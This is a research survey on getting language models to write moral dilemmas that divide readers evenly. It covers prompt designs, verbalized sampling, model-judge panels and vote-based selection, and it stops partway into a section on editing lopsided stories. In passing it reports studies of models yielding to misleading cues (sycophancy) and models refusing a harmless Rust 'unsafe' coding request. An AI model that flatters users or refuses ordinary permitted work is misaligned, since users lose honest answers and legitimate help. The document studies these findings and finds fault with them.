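One more version would test directly whether safety training makes the dilemmas lopsided. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that was instruction-tuned without the safety examples. If that model wrote balanced dilemmas and the same model tuned with the safety examples didn't, those examples would be the likely cause. If both models' dilemmas were equally lopsided, the cause would have to be something else.

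*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined a related question by comparing how often a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, changed the responses of five base models and their tuned versions. Four of the base models gave in to the cues about 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions did. Tuning was evidently responsible for most of that behaviour, although the researchers found a faint trace of it inside the base models, which tuning made three to five times stronger.

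Using the same prompt for every version would be unfair, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead gave each base model the start of a document to continue, and gave the tuned model an ordinary request with an instruction to begin with the same words. The researchers removed the shared opening before judging the texts. For dilemmas, the base model might see the heading of an ethics casebook followed by "A hospital pharmacist finds that". The tuned models should also write some stories from the casebook heading, since otherwise the wording of the prompt could explain any difference.

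Base models will produce more incoherent stories, and readers may split evenly over a story because it confuses them. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each draft should remove the incoherent ones, and the researcher should report how many were removed from each version. Comprehension questions would catch the rest. Readers should also say whether the option they rejected had a moral claim on the character. Otherwise, a base model could score well with stories in which little is at stake.

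None of the studies of diversity, villains or film plots collected votes of this kind. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* came closest because it compared the relevant stages of training, but it measured how varied the responses were rather than collecting votes. The claim that safety training makes dilemmas lopsided is therefore still an inference from other kinds of writing.

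A small study could test this. Suppose lopsided stories divide people 90/10 and balanced ones divide them evenly. In the invented case, tuning would then lower the average balance score from about 0.62 to 0.41. With 100 stories from each version and five votes per story, that difference would be about three standard errors, after the usual correction for small panels. Four versions would need 2,000 votes. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many stories. The stories should come from many different openings, because a tuned model given the same opening 100 times may write nearly the same story each time.

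## Prompting for two defensible sides

The easiest remedy for lopsided dilemmas is to ask the model for a harder story, which a researcher can try without knowing which stage of training causes the problem. Several teams have published prompts that do this by defining a dilemma for the model, demanding equally good options, or supplying a situation that people already disagree about. None of these teams reports having people vote on both its own dilemmas and ones from a plain request such as "Write a moral dilemma", so the best evidence of how well the prompts work is their wording and the stories they produced.

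### Defining a dilemma for the model

Yuan and colleagues prompted their models with a philosopher's definition of a moral dilemma, in which someone faces "two conflicting moral requirements, none of which overrides the other". For each scenario, the model had to explain how two values conflict, write one action for each value, and give a good and a bad consequence of each action. It was not allowed to name the values in the scenario.

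GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet each wrote ten scenarios for every combination of Kidder's four value pairs and 23 settings, such as sport and the military. The researchers kept 1,730 of the 1,840 scenarios and dropped those that were in the wrong format or whose explanation didn't mention both values. An explanation can mention loyalty even when loyalty barely matters in the plot, so this filter can't catch a lopsided story.

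In one printed example, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. If she urges him, the good consequence is that he confesses and the marriage grows stronger, and the bad one is that her sister-in-law becomes distant. If she keeps the secret, his relationship continues undisturbed, but her guilt strains her bond with him. Keeping quiet thus damages the loyalty it was meant to protect, much as it does in the original pharmacist's story.

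In another example, a software developer must choose between cutting corners to meet a deadline and taking the time to make the product secure. The story includes no moral reason to meet the deadline, so the choice is closer to a temptation than a conflict.

Yuan and colleagues then tested 20 models on the collection. The more consistent ones chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and the long term over the short term 84% of the time. Those models may give more weight to truth, or the truth options may have been better. Human votes would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't collect any. The figures also cover only scenarios where a model gave the same answer to four versions of the question, which probably excludes many of the hardest.

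### Demanding equally convincing options

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, directly asked GPT-4o for balanced options. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which traces most moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. GPT-4o wrote scenarios with one action for each concern, following 14 rules, one of which was "All options should be equally convincing".

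GPT-4o also scored its own scenarios, more than 2,500 in all, on 20 questions. The researchers kept 1,079 that scored well and covered the six concerns fairly evenly. One researcher graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand, and GPT-4o's grades matched in over 92% of cases. But the paper gives no separate figure for whether the options were equally convincing, and some other rules, such as writing in the first person, are much easier to check.

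The researchers later had GPT-4o choose among the six actions. If the options were equally convincing, each would get about 17% of the choices. GPT-4o chose the fairness option 33% of the time, the care option 29% and the loyalty option 4%, even though it had written the loyalty options and graded them as convincing. Jotautaitė and colleagues interpret this as a moral preference, and other companies' models showed a similar pattern. But they acknowledge that equally compelling options were hard to create, and that some concerns are easier to illustrate clearly than others.

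Part of the difficulty is that "equally convincing" has two meanings, and the grading questions include both. One question is whether a well-informed person would find all the options equally plausible. Another is whether each option would convince "someone with those beliefs". Only the first kind of balance should make a panel split, because a loyalty option can pass the second test by appealing to people who put loyalty first, even if the panel contains hardly anyone like that.

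The printed example also lacks a conflict. A manager learns that a security flaw could expose customers' personal data. The options include warning the customers, compensating those who lose money, consulting senior management and fixing the flaw with the team. Nothing prevents the manager from doing all four. When the researchers offered GPT-4o each scenario's six actions one at a time, it agreed to an average of 4.4. This doesn't prove that the actions were compatible, because a person can find each of two incompatible actions acceptable. But a prompt for a dilemma should state that choosing one option rules out the other.

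### Ruling out an obvious answer

The prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* tells the model to "avoid an obviously correct answer". It also supplies moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and asks for several people with conflicting interests, along with constraints such as a law, a deadline or a personal loyalty.

The researchers wanted to see whether models change their positions during a debate, so they needed questions on which two models started on opposite sides. They used only 60 of the 600 dilemmas they generated, which doesn't mean the other 540 were too easy. They call the 60 a "counter-position" set. For the safety questions in the same experiment, that means one model accepted a request and another refused it. The paper gives no separate rule for the dilemmas, but the researchers presumably chose them in a similar way. If so, the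 selection reveals little about how people would divide.

The one dilemma printed in full includes arguments for both sides. Street artists plan a loud public-square performance about surveillance but lack permits for amplified sound and projections. Earlier events have kept neighbours awake, and the city worries about crowds near a bus lane. Civil liberties advocates argue that a slow permit office shouldn't be able to delay political expression.

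However, the story also lets officials approve a smaller performance. The prompt called for "multiple plausible options", and the model supplied a compromise that the final yes-or-no question leaves out. The artists say that their message would lose its impact in a changed format. Still, panels in Choi and colleagues' study chose an added option on about three in five dilemmas, so many readers would probably want this one too.

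### Why balanced wording is not enough

A model can follow an instruction to be balanced without making the choice any harder. Suppose it has to give one good and one bad consequence for each of the pharmacist's options:

| Option | Good consequence | Bad consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Report the friend | Patients are safer | The friend is upset for a while |
| Stay silent | The friend avoids an awkward meeting | A patient may get the wrong dose |

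Each option has one advantage and one disadvantage, all of similar length, but hardly anyone would choose to stay silent. Word limits have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues' prompt for expanding the options in an existing set of dilemmas limited each one to 25 words. This keeps one side from looking more developed than the other but doesn't make them equally strong.

A language model's training data probably includes many texts that present two sides in matching form, such as lists of pros and cons, and far fewer that record how a panel voted on a story. The word "balanced" in a prompt may therefore make the model more likely to write two matching sides without making a panel more likely to split evenly over them. Nobody has tested this explanation on dilemmas.

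One experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that adding consequences to both sides of a dilemma can have little effect on a model's choice. After a model chose an action, they asked again with a bad consequence attached to that action and a good one attached to the other. GPT-4o changed its answer in only 5.6% of scenarios, and four other models did so in 9% to 10%. The researchers conclude that larger models tend to stick to their principles whatever the outcome. But the consequences may have been too weak. For example, the risk of a cooler relationship with a sister-in-law is a poor reason to hide an affair. Some smaller models changed their answers in up to 32% of scenarios, perhaps because any extra text can sway them.

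People can catch the worst cases without a full vote. *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark for models that play characters, required annotators to reject dilemmas whose options were "redundant, trivially dominant, or effectively equivalent" and told them not to inject personal moral preferences. This check should catch the problem in the table above. Because a vote records people's choices, it is better suited to subtler cases, in which an annotator can see a reason for each option but would never choose one of them.

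### Starting from a situation that divides people

Another approach is seeding, in which the researcher gives the model a specific starting point. Varied seeds keep the model from repeating the same few plots, and a contested seed might produce a story that divides readers.

Chiu and colleagues chose the seed actions for DailyDilemmas using labels in Social Chemistry that estimate how many people would agree with a judgement of each action. They took some actions with estimated agreement of about 50% and others with 75% to 90%. Few people disagree near the top of that range, so some seeds may have been fairly easy before GPT-4 added anything.

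After GPT-4 turned a seed into a three-sentence dilemma, it wrote two 80-word stories, one about what might go wrong if the main character took the action and one about what might go wrong if they didn't. It then listed the people affected and the values at stake for each. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas. Neither these later steps nor the sampling by topic would remove a lopsided dilemma.

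To check the dilemmas' realism, the researchers took 30 posts from the r/AmITheAsshole forum, found the three most similar dilemmas for each, and judged about half of the pairs to be truly alike. The closest thing to a human vote on any of these prompts comes from Shafiei and colleagues, whose three annotators disagreed over adapted DailyDilemmas stories. But they had no stories from a plain prompt for comparison, so their result can't show that seeding caused the disagreement.

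Seeds with real votes have an advantage over those with estimated votes. Russo and colleagues scored 22,451 forum posts by how strongly commenters agreed. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses 135 posts from the same forum, chosen partly by the share of commenters in the minority, to range from highly divided to nearly settled. A researcher could start from the divided ones.

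That requires a cutoff. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of how models handle questions without a consensus, generally drops a question if more than 70% of annotators gave the same answer. That keeps questions with a balance score of at least 0.84, although some lopsided questions will pass by chance if the panels are small.

The votes also apply to the original post, and the model's version may divide people differently. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o to convert forum posts into short dilemmas, with five items from DailyDilemmas as examples. Shortening a long post this way may remove the detail that made it contentious. The example items can also cause problems, since some DailyDilemmas items were unclear and had to be removed by hand in that study, including one about donating flowers to a hospital. A researcher who uses real posts should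 therefore collect new votes on the rewritten versions.

Other teams have started from a conflict instead of a situation. Fränken and colleagues used causal templates, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used novels. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese moral rules, pairs rules that contradict each other. One program finds rules on similar subjects, and another estimates how likely they are to conflict. The model then writes a scenario with one option for each rule and a third as a distractor.

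*C-VARC* is unusual in comparing a plainer prompt with one that supplies rules. It maps 1,200 scenarios from each by similarity. The map can show whether the rules made the scenarios more varied, but not whether people would divide over them. Contradictory rules don't guarantee a split either. "Always report a crime" and "never betray a friend" can conflict when a friend commits murder or a parking offence, but few people would find either case difficult.

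### How a prompt can favour one side

The wording of the question can favour one side even when the facts of the story are balanced. DailyDilemmas describes stealing the roommate's pizza as "satisfying your immediate hunger but potentially violating your roommate's rights", which sets a passing desire against a right. In the pharmaceutical company story, the question "Should you risk your job and stability to expose the truth?" makes speaking up sound brave. "Should you put your family's income at risk over a suspicion?" would favour silence, partly because it calls a discovery a suspicion.

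Prompts can also make dilemmas lopsided. For *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese to measure how well models' answers match widely shared values. In the English translation of their prompt, they ask the model for a realistic scenario with an obvious value conflict, then tell it to describe the struggles and obstacles the main character faces when "practicing positive values". These difficulties may come from family ties, social pressure or lack of money, among other things.

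This wording gives one side a positive value and the other whatever makes that value hard to act on. Some obstacles are also duties, such as supporting a family, but others are merely unpleasant. If reporting is the positive value in the pharmacist's story, a model could satisfy the prompt with a frightening manager and an angry friend, without including the promise, which is the best reason for staying silent.

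The printed dilemmas only partly follow this pattern. In one, a lawyer for a property company knows that most of the security cameras are broken and that burglars have injured residents. If she pushes for repairs, she may lose the income her family depends on. That gives her a moral reason to stay silent, but the option to stay silent includes the words "abandons professional ethics", so readers see a judgment of the choice before they can weigh it themselves.

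In another story, organisers cancel the ramp they promised to a craft teacher who uses a wheelchair. She can ask for a temporary ramp, appeal to the public, try to get over the obstacle by herself or withdraw. None of these is plainly wrong, and the difficulty is mostly in judging what will work. In a third, a company's overuse of a natural resource threatens an endangered species, but the company's collapse could cause famine and violence, which is a very serious reason for leniency.

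Annotators marked one option in every dilemma as the best fit with "universal values", and the scoring gives that option one and a half times the weight of the others. In the endangered species dilemma, they chose lawful reporting combined with a plan to protect people's livelihoods, a third option that serves both sides. Hao and colleagues say this case isn't a simple matter of right and wrong, and they chose a moderate weight so that other reasonable answers would still earn credit.

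Human annotators also revised each story by adding plausible reasons to act against the favoured values. In a story about a pesticide dealer who wants to switch to safer products, the additions included his father's opposition and a threatened boycott by other dealers. But they also included a government ban on the pesticides, and the revised story has villagers falling ill from the water. Those two facts strengthen the case for switching, which was already the stronger one.

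A favoured option makes sense in a benchmark that measures agreement with shared values, but a researcher who wants contested dilemmas should be careful about copying the prompt. Hao and colleagues had annotators check that scenarios were clear and realistic but didn't test how evenly people divided over them.

### A prompt for the pharmacist's story

The prompt below is an untested illustration. It has the model write the strongest moral case for each side before it writes the story. Once the model has written a serious argument for keeping the secret, it should be more likely to include the facts that support that argument. The prompt also has the model say whom each choice would wrong, to rule out obstacles that wrong nobody, such as an awkward conversation. Finally, it tells the model to close off third options and leave out mitigating details.

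This prompt may not help. Yi and colleagues found that asking models to reason first didn't make them better at playing villains, and a model might write two strong arguments and then a weak story. The argument it writes first might also be stronger, so a researcher should swap steps 1 and 2 in half of the runs. To test whether the prompt helps, researchers could collect stories about many professions, some from this prompt and some from a plain request, and have people vote on them without knowing which prompt produced each.

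> Plan and write a moral dilemma about a hospital pharmacist who learns that a friend and colleague has been taking painkillers from the hospital's stock. The pharmacist can report the friend or keep the secret, and thoughtful readers should disagree about which to do. First, write the strongest moral case for each choice, in about 80 words each, and explain who would be wronged by the other choice. The case for keeping the secret must not rely on fear, embarrassment or the pharmacist's own career. List the facts that each case depends on. If a fair-minded reader would dismiss either case, change the facts and write both cases again. Next, list the ways the pharmacist could avoid the choice, such as waiting a week, sending the friend on sick leave or persuading her to confess, and find a believable fact that rules out each one. Then write the story in 120 to 180 words, under its own heading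 so that readers can see it without the two cases. Include all the facts from your planning, but leave out the arguments. Do not add anything that makes either choice less harmful, such as a support scheme, another job offer or an assurance that no patient was affected. Make both choices actions, such as signing a false stock count and handing the true figures to a manager. Stop before anyone decides, confesses or finds out. End with one question that names both actions in plain words, without praising or criticising either.

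## Sampling many dilemmas and keeping the contested ones

Even a careful prompt will produce some lopsided stories. But generating drafts takes very little effort, so a researcher can make a thousand, find out which ones divide people and discard the rest. This works only if the drafts differ, because a thousand versions of nearly the same pharmacist's story are little more useful than one.

### Getting drafts that differ

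Raising the temperature may have little effect on a tuned model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest setting available, the first choice would be about 1,100 times as likely. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17.

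Stories leave more room for chance, because a different word early on can change everything after it. But high temperatures also damage the writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites research by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which temperature was only weakly related to how novel a text seemed and more strongly related to how incoherent it was. Confused readers may split evenly over an incoherent story, and the researcher would then keep it.

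Telling a model to avoid one answer can make it overuse another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. A researcher who bans hospital stories might get a long run of school stories instead. Changing the prompt from call to call is more promising. In a simulated opinion survey, shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question each time brought GPT-4o's answers 21% closer to those of real respondents.

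Base models write less predictable stories than tuned models do. Nik Khah and Bahreini took the model from each training stage of two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had it write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured how well an unrelated base model could predict each next token. The tuned models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's in the OLMo-2 family, and about 24% to 25% less in the Zephyr family. Almost all of the drop came with instruction tuning, before preference training. But when the researchers tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable, enough of them came out broken to rule out a fair comparison. Anyone who uses a base model will probably have to throw away more drafts.

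Using several generators may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the meanings of different models' responses to the same open-ended requests and reports average similarities of 71% to 82%. Switching languages may not help much either, since *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the effect to be widespread across 23 models and 13 languages.

However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts, which are bound to be less alike. A fairer baseline would be responses to the same prompt that express different ideas. Two stories about a pharmacist and stolen painkillers will share many words even if one centers on a promise and the other on a patient's safety. So the similarity figures don't show that a second generator is useless, but they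 are a reason to check what it adds.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of the lost variety to typicality bias, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no access to the model's settings. The researcher asks for several responses at once, each with its probability, such as "Write five moral dilemmas about a pharmacist, with their probabilities".

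They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt requests one story, that response is a familiar story, but if it requests five stories with probabilities, the response is a range of stories, which should resemble the range in the pretraining text. Jang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4o failed to produce the requested proportions over separate calls but got them almost exactly right when it wrote a list of answers in one call.

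To test the method on fiction, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 continuations of each story opening from a range of models. On the measure they had used for Tulu 3, average diversity was 22.2% with separate requests, 29.6% with requests for a plain list of five and 34.7% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling reached 38.2% when the models also reasoned before writing. Human raters noticed a smaller difference. On a four-point scale where 4 meant very dissimilar, they rated pairs of stories 2.74 on average for separate requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling.

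The researcher can also ask for unusual responses, such as five stories with probabilities below 0.01. Lower thresholds increased diversity in the one model the paper shows. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones. The basic version sometimes reduced quality, though less in the larger models.

Asking for probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling helpful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o's coverage score after 100 answers was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, verbalized sampling scored slightly higher, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%. Stories differ a lot from simple questions, so a researcher might try both kinds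 of request and keep whichever gives more distinct plots.

If a model labels a dilemma "probability 0.08", that number is its estimate of how likely the story is as a response. It doesn't measure how many readers would choose each option.

### Why variety isn't balance

Verbalized sampling could produce five dilemmas with different plots, from stolen painkillers to a colleague's fake degree, that are all easy because each includes a manager who has promised not to punish anyone.

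A measure of diversity would barely distinguish the two versions of the stolen-painkiller story, the one with the no-punishment programme and the one with the promise, because they have the same characters, setting and theft. But only the second gives the pharmacist much reason to stay silent.

Asking for improbable stories doesn't solve the problem, because a story can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its moral conflict, such as being set on a cruise ship. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes a related point about models that have to draw answers in stated proportions. Restoring diversity to a model's answers doesn't ensure that they come up at the right rates.

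Variety is still useful because a researcher can select balanced dilemmas only if the model has written some. If one plot in ten is balanced and a thousand drafts use only five plots, there is a 59% chance that none of the drafts is balanced. With a hundred plots, that chance falls to about 1 in 40,000.

### Keeping the scenarios on which models disagree

The easiest way to sort drafts is to have other models answer them and keep those that get different answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind verbalized sampling.) They were looking for contradictions and gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

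The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value against the other. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions. The researchers used three models because each had its own style and tended towards different topics, which is some evidence that mixing models adds variety. They had all three reason before writing because this produced harder questions that fitted the values better.

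Even so, the first drafts were often neutral and had little at stake. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite piece of music, and a refusal would hardly bother anyone. The researchers therefore had each question rewritten twice, once to lean heavily towards each value. In one of the printed questions, someone with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

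These variants are harder for an assistant because it is awkward to defend one option to a user who badly wants the other. Rewriting an ordinary dilemma in the same way would probably make the choice easier by strengthening one side.

The rewriting tripled the number of questions, and more than 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete drafts. They say the set has too few scenarios about real biological and chemical dangers because safety measures blocked many of those requests. Safety measures can therefore remove some of the most serious conflicts before anyone selects from a collection, though this doesn't show that the remaining scenarios are lopsided.

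Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the questions. For each question, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it. A model placed each of the twelve answers on both scales. The disagreement score is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the twelve scores on the first and second value. If six models score 1 on a value and six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the researchers' threshold. Any set of scores that reaches it must include two models at least three points apart, such as one that favours a value and one that opposes it. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across all twelve models.

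A high standard deviation doesn't always mean an even split. If eleven models score a scenario 6 and one scores it 0, the standard deviation is about 1.66, so the scenario passes even though the models nearly agree. A scenario that six models score 2 and six score 4 is evenly split, but it fails because its standard deviation is only 1. The standard deviation increases with the distance between answers, so a researcher looking for contested dilemmas also needs similar numbers of models on each side.

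### Models can disagree where people agree

The stress test used no human votes, and some of its examples suggest that people would have disagreed about different scenarios than the models did. In one, a user asks for a short piece of code that uses "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where "unsafe" is a standard technical term. Smaller models helped and some larger ones refused, though programmers would presumably agree that the request was harmless.

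In another example, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed over a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most such differences to Opus's filter for biological risks, so the disagreement reflected the filter more than the difficulty of the question.

Models can also agree on a question that might divide people. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers point out that vaccines have become politically controversial, and people might well disagree about whether an assistant should write the essay. A filter based on disagreement among those five models would discard the question.

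Models may also agree because they have learned to respond in similar ways. Five of the twelve models came from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, and models from the same company tended to express similar values. For example, Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's stressed efficiency. The twelve models therefore provide fewer independent judgments, and less varied ones, than twelve strangers would.

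Asking one model the same question many times won't reveal whether it is undecided. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as various imaginary people, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the pairings.

Asking the model to predict how the whole population would answer worked better. On 100 questions from American surveys, about 22% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the actual results, compared with 46% for the imaginary people's pooled answers. In a dilemma with two options, a 22-point error could turn a 50/50 vote into a prediction of 72/28, or an 85/15 vote into 63/37. Such predictions could help a researcher discard the most one-sided drafts, but they are too rough to identify the balanced ones.

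### Panels of model judges

A researcher can ask models whether a dilemma is balanced instead of asking them to resolve it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used a psychological theory that arranges 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring, in a circle, with conflicting values far apart. The values fall into four larger groups, and pairing values from different groups gave 132 pairs. OpenAI models wrote about a dozen scenarios for each pair, 1,501 in all. Each scenario came with two short responses, one for each value in the pair.

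Three OpenAI models judged every scenario. They checked whether it asked for advice, whether the two sides really conflicted, whether both were about equally defensible and whether the wording favoured one of them. They also identified the main value on each side, and the researchers dropped scenarios where these values didn't match the original pair.

The paper doesn't say how many drafts the judges rejected. Its rule for keeping a scenario requires enough conflict and balanced rhetoric but doesn't mention a minimum score for equal defensibility, the property most likely to divide people. The pharmacist's no-punishment story could use perfectly neutral language and still leave hardly any case for silence.

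One printed scenario is harder than that. A photographer or journalist has won a six-month residency to document street vendors. They also organise medicine deliveries for older neighbours and look after a sister's newborn twins in the evenings so she can sleep. If they leave, others could take over, but "some small but real harms could slip through". Each choice has a serious reason behind it, though the narrator could compromise by staying and covering local vendors. No panel has voted on the scenario. The paper's human studies asked people to rate the logic and values of advice about the scenarios, not to choose a side.

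Since all the judges came from the same company as the generators, they might share the generators' blind spots. A model biased toward treating support schemes as realistic might add one when writing a story and approve of it when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested a similar worry about style. They had models from each training stage of two families choose the better of two stories, always from the other family. Training had made the models' own stories more predictable, but it barely changed which stories they preferred as judges. For every trained judge, the best estimate of the increase in preference for the more predictable story was under one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

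This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a model's writing habits need not become its preferences when judging. But the models were small, and the study measured predictable prose rather than moral balance. Training did give the judges other faults, such as making them more sensitive to story length and to the order of the two stories. When judging creativity, one judge preferred a scrambled version of a story to the original 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite evidence that judges favour answers from related models.

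Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results suggest that a model judge may also be biased against certain values. They told a GPT-4o judge to rate the logic of advice and ignore which values it favoured. Advice based on personal values, such as achievement, still averaged 3.68 out of 5, while advice based on social values, such as caring, averaged 3.86. The researchers suspect that the judge was partly penalising the values themselves. If a judge undervalues ambition, it will rate a scenario as balanced only when the case for ambition is unusually strong, and human readers may then find the scenario lopsided.

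Shared errors also make a panel less useful. Suppose one story in ten is balanced, and each of three judges is right about any story 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 10% of the lopsided stories, and 49% of the stories that pass are balanced. If all three make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge, so it passes 20% of the lopsided stories, and only 31% of the stories that pass are balanced.

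Judges from different companies probably make more independent errors. In the stress test, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and each pair agreed only about 68% to 77% of the time. That could mean that the judges miss different problems, or that the specification is vague. Researchers could learn more by testing the judges first. Nik Khah and Bahreini required each judge to prefer a real story to its scrambled copy at least 80% of the time. For dilemmas, a judge could compare a balanced story with a copy that includes a mitigating detail, such as another job for the friend. Researchers should exclude any judge that can't identify the balanced story as the harder one.

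### Selecting by human votes

Human votes avoid these problems because they measure the split directly, but a small panel lets many easy stories through. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts truly divide people 50/50 and the other 90% divide them 85/15. Suppose also that a researcher shows each draft to five people and keeps it if they split three to two.

For a balanced story, 20 of the 32 equally likely vote patterns give a three-to-two split, so it passes 62.5% of the time. A lopsided story passes only about 16% of the time, but there are nine times as many lopsided stories. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 63 balanced stories and 146 lopsided ones pass, so only 30% of the resulting collection is balanced.

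Now suppose 20 people read each draft, and the researcher keeps it if 8 to 12 of them choose the first option. A balanced draft passes 74% of the time and a lopsided one 0.6% of the time, so about 93% of the drafts kept are balanced.

The larger panel needs four times as many votes. A researcher could save some of them by giving every draft five votes and then asking 20 new people about only the stories that split three to two:

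| Panel for each draft | Balanced stories kept | Lopsided stories kept | Balanced share | Votes for 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 63 | 146 | 30% | 5,000 |
| 20 people | 74 | 5 | 93% | 20,000 |
| 5 people, then 20 new people | 46 | 1 | 98% | about 9,200 |

The two-step method discards more of the balanced stories, but it uses about 200 votes for each one it keeps, compared with about 270 for the single panel of 20. Because extra drafts are easier to get than votes, the two-step method is usually the better choice.

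These results depend heavily on the share of drafts that are balanced. If a better prompt raised that share from 10% to 30%, five people per draft would give a collection that is 62% balanced, and 20 would give one that is 98% balanced. If only 2% of the drafts were balanced, the figures would be 7% and 72%. The votes that Shafiei and colleagues collected on adapted DailyDilemmas stories suggest that some collections start with a fairly large share of contested stories.

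Real drafts also don't fall into two neat groups. A story that divides people 70/30 would pass the 20-person test about 23% of the time, which may be acceptable because its balance score is 0.84. But votes alone can't exclude confusing or trivial stories. The researcher should remove incoherent drafts before the vote and ask voters about the moral claim of the option they rejected.

### Why kept stories need new voters

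The votes used to select a story can't also be used to measure how contested it is. Under the five-person rule, every story in the collection has a three-to-two vote, which gives a balance score of 0.96. But 70% of these stories divide people 85/15, so the true average score is about 0.66. The usual correction for small panels increases the error by raising 0.96 to an impossible 1.2.

The lopsided stories got into the collection because their five readers happened to include two or three people with the minority view. A new panel of five probably wouldn't, so if the researcher showed the whole collection to new panels, only about 30% of the stories would split three to two again.

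Asking the original voters again wouldn't reveal that the story is lopsided. People mostly repeat their answers, as Boerstler and colleagues found in their kidney study, so the story would still look contested.

With 20 people per draft, the problem is much smaller. In the invented case, the stories that pass have an average observed score of 0.98 and a true average of 0.97. The gap would be wider in a real collection with many 70/30 stories, so new votes are still worth collecting. Getting 100 for each of the 79 stories that pass would take 7,900 votes. The researcher should report the new scores for all 79 stories, because dropping those that look lopsided in the new votes would select on the scores again and make the remaining scores too high.

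This method discards about 920 of every 1,000 drafts. Some may be lopsided only because of one sentence, such as the one about the clinic across town that has offered to hire the pharmacist's friend.

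## Editing a lopsided dilemma into a real conflict

A lopsided draft often needs only a few changed sentences, so a researcher who has already paid for votes on it may do better to repair it than to discard it. The repair has five steps:

1. Find out which option readers favour and which fact makes them favour it.
2. Delete the mitigating details that help that option.
3. Remove any built-in resolution.
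4. Close each third option with a reason that readers will believe.
5. Add weight to the weaker side, one fact at a time, and check the effect with votes.

### Finding the fact that tips the story

A vote on the original story shows which side readers favour. To find out why, the researcher can delete one suspicious detail at a time and show each version to new readers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model delete one unimportant sentence from a dilemma and leave the rest alone. The researcher would have to change the prompt to ask for a sentence that matters. A second prompt in the paper changes one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, which would make a useful control. If changing the weather moves the vote as much as deleting the no-punishment programme does, there is little evidence that the programme was tilting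 the story.

Deleting details one at a time can miss the cause when more than one detail is enough to make a story lopsided. If the no-punishment programme and the request for treatment would each be enough to make readers report the pharmacist's friend, removing either fact alone won't change their answer. The researcher should therefore also delete all the suspicious details and put them back one by one.

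Readers can also say what a dilemma is missing. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that takes a short description of a situation, such as lying to a friend, and generates the question whose answer would matter most to a moral judgement. An answer can support the first judgement (a "strengthener") or undermine it (a "weakener"). A researcher could ask a few readers what else they would want to know before deciding. If several ask whether the hospital offers treatment, the story should include that detail.

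### The pharmacist's story, before and after

The original story was this:

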